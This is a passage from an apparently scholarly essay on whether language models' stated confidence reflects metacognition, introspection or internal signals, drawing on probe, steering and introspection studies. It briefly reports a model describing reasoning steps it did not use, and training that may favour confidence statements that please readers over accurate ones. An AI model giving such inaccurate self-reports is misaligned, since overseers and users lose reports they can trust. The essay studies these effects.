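If "90% sure" is a readout of an internal state, it isn't evidence that the model has a concept of itself or of belief. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, show how a model could report an internal state without either concept. They chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences about moral and immoral behaviour 0 or 1 according to where each sentence's activations fell along that direction. The model saw a series of labelled sentences, then had to label a new one.

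Llama 3.1 8B reported its activations along a given direction more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. It also learned to report its activations along directions with no clear meaning, especially those along which the activations varied most. But it did much worse than an ideal observer of the activations would have, so it could report only part of the information in them.

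The labels were bare numbers, and a model can give the right one without any concept of a mind. A sceptic could add that the model was only classifying sentences, because the sentence determines the activations. Perner raised the same challenge to the monkey experiments. Whichever interpretation is right, a model can learn to report its activations accurately without representing them as its own. It may still have a self-concept, but reports like these aren't evidence for one.

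Whether to call this "metacognition" is partly a choice of words. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of the term for language models. Some researchers use it for any revision of an answer, and others for a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations. Proust's definition would probably exclude models, because it requires conscious feelings, and there is no good evidence that models have them.

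For implicit metacognition, Shea and colleagues require only that a system use information about its own processing for control. Steering experiments come closer to showing this than probes do. A confidence statement can therefore be a procedural readout in a limited sense that involves monitoring but makes no claim about feelings.

### What has training selected the words for?

On one common view in philosophy, a trait's function is whatever it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because it is why animals with hearts survived. Shea and colleagues' bold claim about explicit metacognition is about function in this sense.

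Training is also a form of selection, because it keeps parameter changes that improve a model's score. Shea and colleagues wrote about people and other animals, and apparently nobody has yet applied their theory to language models, so applying it here is an inference. Steyvers and Peters come closest. They cite Frith on how confidence helps people work together, and they suggest that training on human preferences has taught models to leave out their doubts, but they don't ask what function training gives to the confidence reports that models still give.

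| Training | What earns a better score | Function this would give "90% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token of human text | Appearing where a human writer would use it |
| Preference training | Writing answers that people like | Pleasing or reassuring the reader |
| Training with a simulated listener | Having right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected | Persuading a listener to accept right answers |
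| Brier penalty | Stating a number close to the true chance of being right | Tracking accuracy |
| Reward for choosing when to answer | Saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer | None, unless the model uses the words to decide |

If this is right, the same words have different functions in different models, and so count as defective for different reasons. A model that has only been pretrained and writes "90% sure" where a forum user would is doing what training selected it to do, even if its answers are right only half the time. In a model trained with the Brier penalty, the same performance would be a malfunction. Many models go through several kinds of training, and a later stage can give the same words a new function, much as feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any fly.

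A phrase can also spread without having a function. If developers reward whole answers, and good answers happen to contain "I'm confident", training may favour the phrase too, just as evolution favoured the sound of the heart because it came with pumping. Researchers can test for this by rerunning the training with the link between the phrase and good answers broken. Cacioli did something similar by shuffling the confidence targets between questions, which removed the improvement in discrimination. Nobody can rerun human evolution without cooperation, so function may be easier to establish for models than for people.

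Kumaran suggests that current training may reward confidence signals for regulating style, caution and abstention without tying them closely to the truth. This would explain why stated confidence predicts decisions better than it predicts correctness, but his experiments don't test this explanation.

The human argument also depends on conditions that don't hold for models:

- **Access.** The signals in a model aren't locked away like those in a person's head. A developer can read its token probabilities and activations directly, and two copies of one model could in principle exchange activations.
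- **Order.** Animals were acting on uncertainty long before anyone could talk about it. A language model learns to write about confidence in pretraining, often before anyone trains it on when to answer. If Shea and colleagues are right, people turned a public skill to private use. A model may be learning to act on a kind of talk that it first copied.
- **Benefit.** In people, honest confidence could spread only if it somehow benefited the speaker. A model gains only what the developer's reward provides, so training can select for a report that helps listeners, or for one that merely pleases them.
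- **Audience.** A model's own words can affect what it does next, as the sentences that researchers inserted into models' reasoning showed, so a statement can inform a listener and steer the model at the same time. People can talk to themselves too, but a model that reasons in writing does so routinely.

A reward that depends on how listeners respond resembles the pressure Shea and colleagues describe, but it comes from the developer rather than from the benefits of cooperating.

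### Is it introspection?

A confidence statement can have a function without being introspective. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" test, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan apply the test to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described how it had written it, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They attribute this account to imitation of human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was set high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature,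 it wrote something strange about stampeding hordes and correctly answered "high". It wasn't always right, but they count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the judgement through the sentence.

They add that a model could assess its uncertainty in a similar way, by privately answering a question several times and reporting how well the answers agreed. People's confidence seems to work partly this way too.

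The results on readiness to submit raise a problem for applying this test to "90% sure". The internal state seems to cause the statement, which meets half of the test. But the statement seems to be about the chance of being right, while the state is mostly about whether the model will submit. The statement could then be a fairly good readout of the model's readiness to submit but a poor description of its chance of being right. Kumaran concludes more generally that a self-report may track something other than what it appears to be about.

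Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, thinks the lightweight test is too weak and gives three arguments against attributing introspection to current models. The first is that introspection needs a subject who persists over time. A person's earlier and later states are linked by memories, beliefs and desires that cause one another. A chatbot has only the text of the conversation, which it rereads at each turn, perhaps on different machines.

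The second argument concerns whose state the report is about. I can mistake anger for hunger, but it makes no sense for me to feel hungry and wonder whether the hungry person is me. Gemini judged its temperature from text, and it could have judged another model's text in the same way. Zakharova compares this to a person who rereads her own paragraph and concludes from its muddled style that she must have been anxious. Anyone else could make the same inference from her behaviour.

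Her third argument is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. The thermostats in a smart heating system track each room, adjust one another and send updates to the owner's phone, but nobody thinks they introspect.

The argument about whose state it is works well against the temperature case, and would also apply to a model that compared its own sampled answers. It is weaker when the information isn't in the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted representations directly in models' activations and checked whether the models' reports about themselves changed. The models sometimes detected these changes but usually failed. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. A reader of the conversation couldn't have made these reports, because the planted representations weren't in it.

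Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. Kim and Kang's results on confidence aren't encouraging. The models were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's, which is a bias towards their own answers rather than insight into them.

Someone who treats "90% sure" as a readout can accept all three arguments. A thermometer gives readings without a persisting subject, and Zakharova denies that monitoring is introspection but does not deny that models monitor themselves. Her argument about persistence is a stronger objection to treating the statement as a commitment, because a promise needs someone who is still around to keep it. Within one conversation, the written record may be enough to hold a model to what it said. But Comșa and Shanahan point out that a different model could take over the same record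 and continue as though it had written all of it.

### Difficulty, and words that come loose

A model's confidence statement might track how hard a question is for everyone rather than the model's own chance of answering it correctly. To test this, researchers could give the same football and chemistry questions to two models, one better at football and the other better at chemistry. If the ratings reflect general difficulty, each model's ratings will predict the other's successes about as well as its own. Listeners might still find such ratings useful, but the ratings would be about the questions, so they wouldn't be metacognition even in Shea and colleagues' broad sense.

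The evidence is mixed. In the Delegate Game, apparent difficulty often mattered more than the models' own uncertainty. Kumaran found that stated confidence still predicted models' decisions after controlling for question difficulty. Comșa and Shanahan describe an experiment in which models learned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models' behaviour. This suggests that models have some access to facts about themselves, though the advantage was small and appeared only on short tasks.

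Another objection is that training may shape a model's confidence statements separately from the signal they are supposed to reflect. Ji-An and colleagues describe a clear example of this kind of separation that doesn't involve confidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, one of which estimated that the sum was near 92. When asked how it got the answer, it described steps it hadn't used.

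Something similar may happen with confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes on open models' activations gave better confidence estimates than the models' own statements in all three domains tested. The information was usually easiest to read in the middle layers (around 16 to 24), and calibration often got worse in the last layers. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the models' statements are disconnected from a signal the models use.

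To find out whether a model's confidence statements depend on an internal signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the statements change, and they have to do this for each model and each way of asking. In Qwen3-4B, amplifying the features for doubt corrected nearly all the overconfident answers in ordinary words but almost none of the numerical ratings from 1 to 5. The model's use of "might" therefore behaved like a readout of those features, unlike its ratings.
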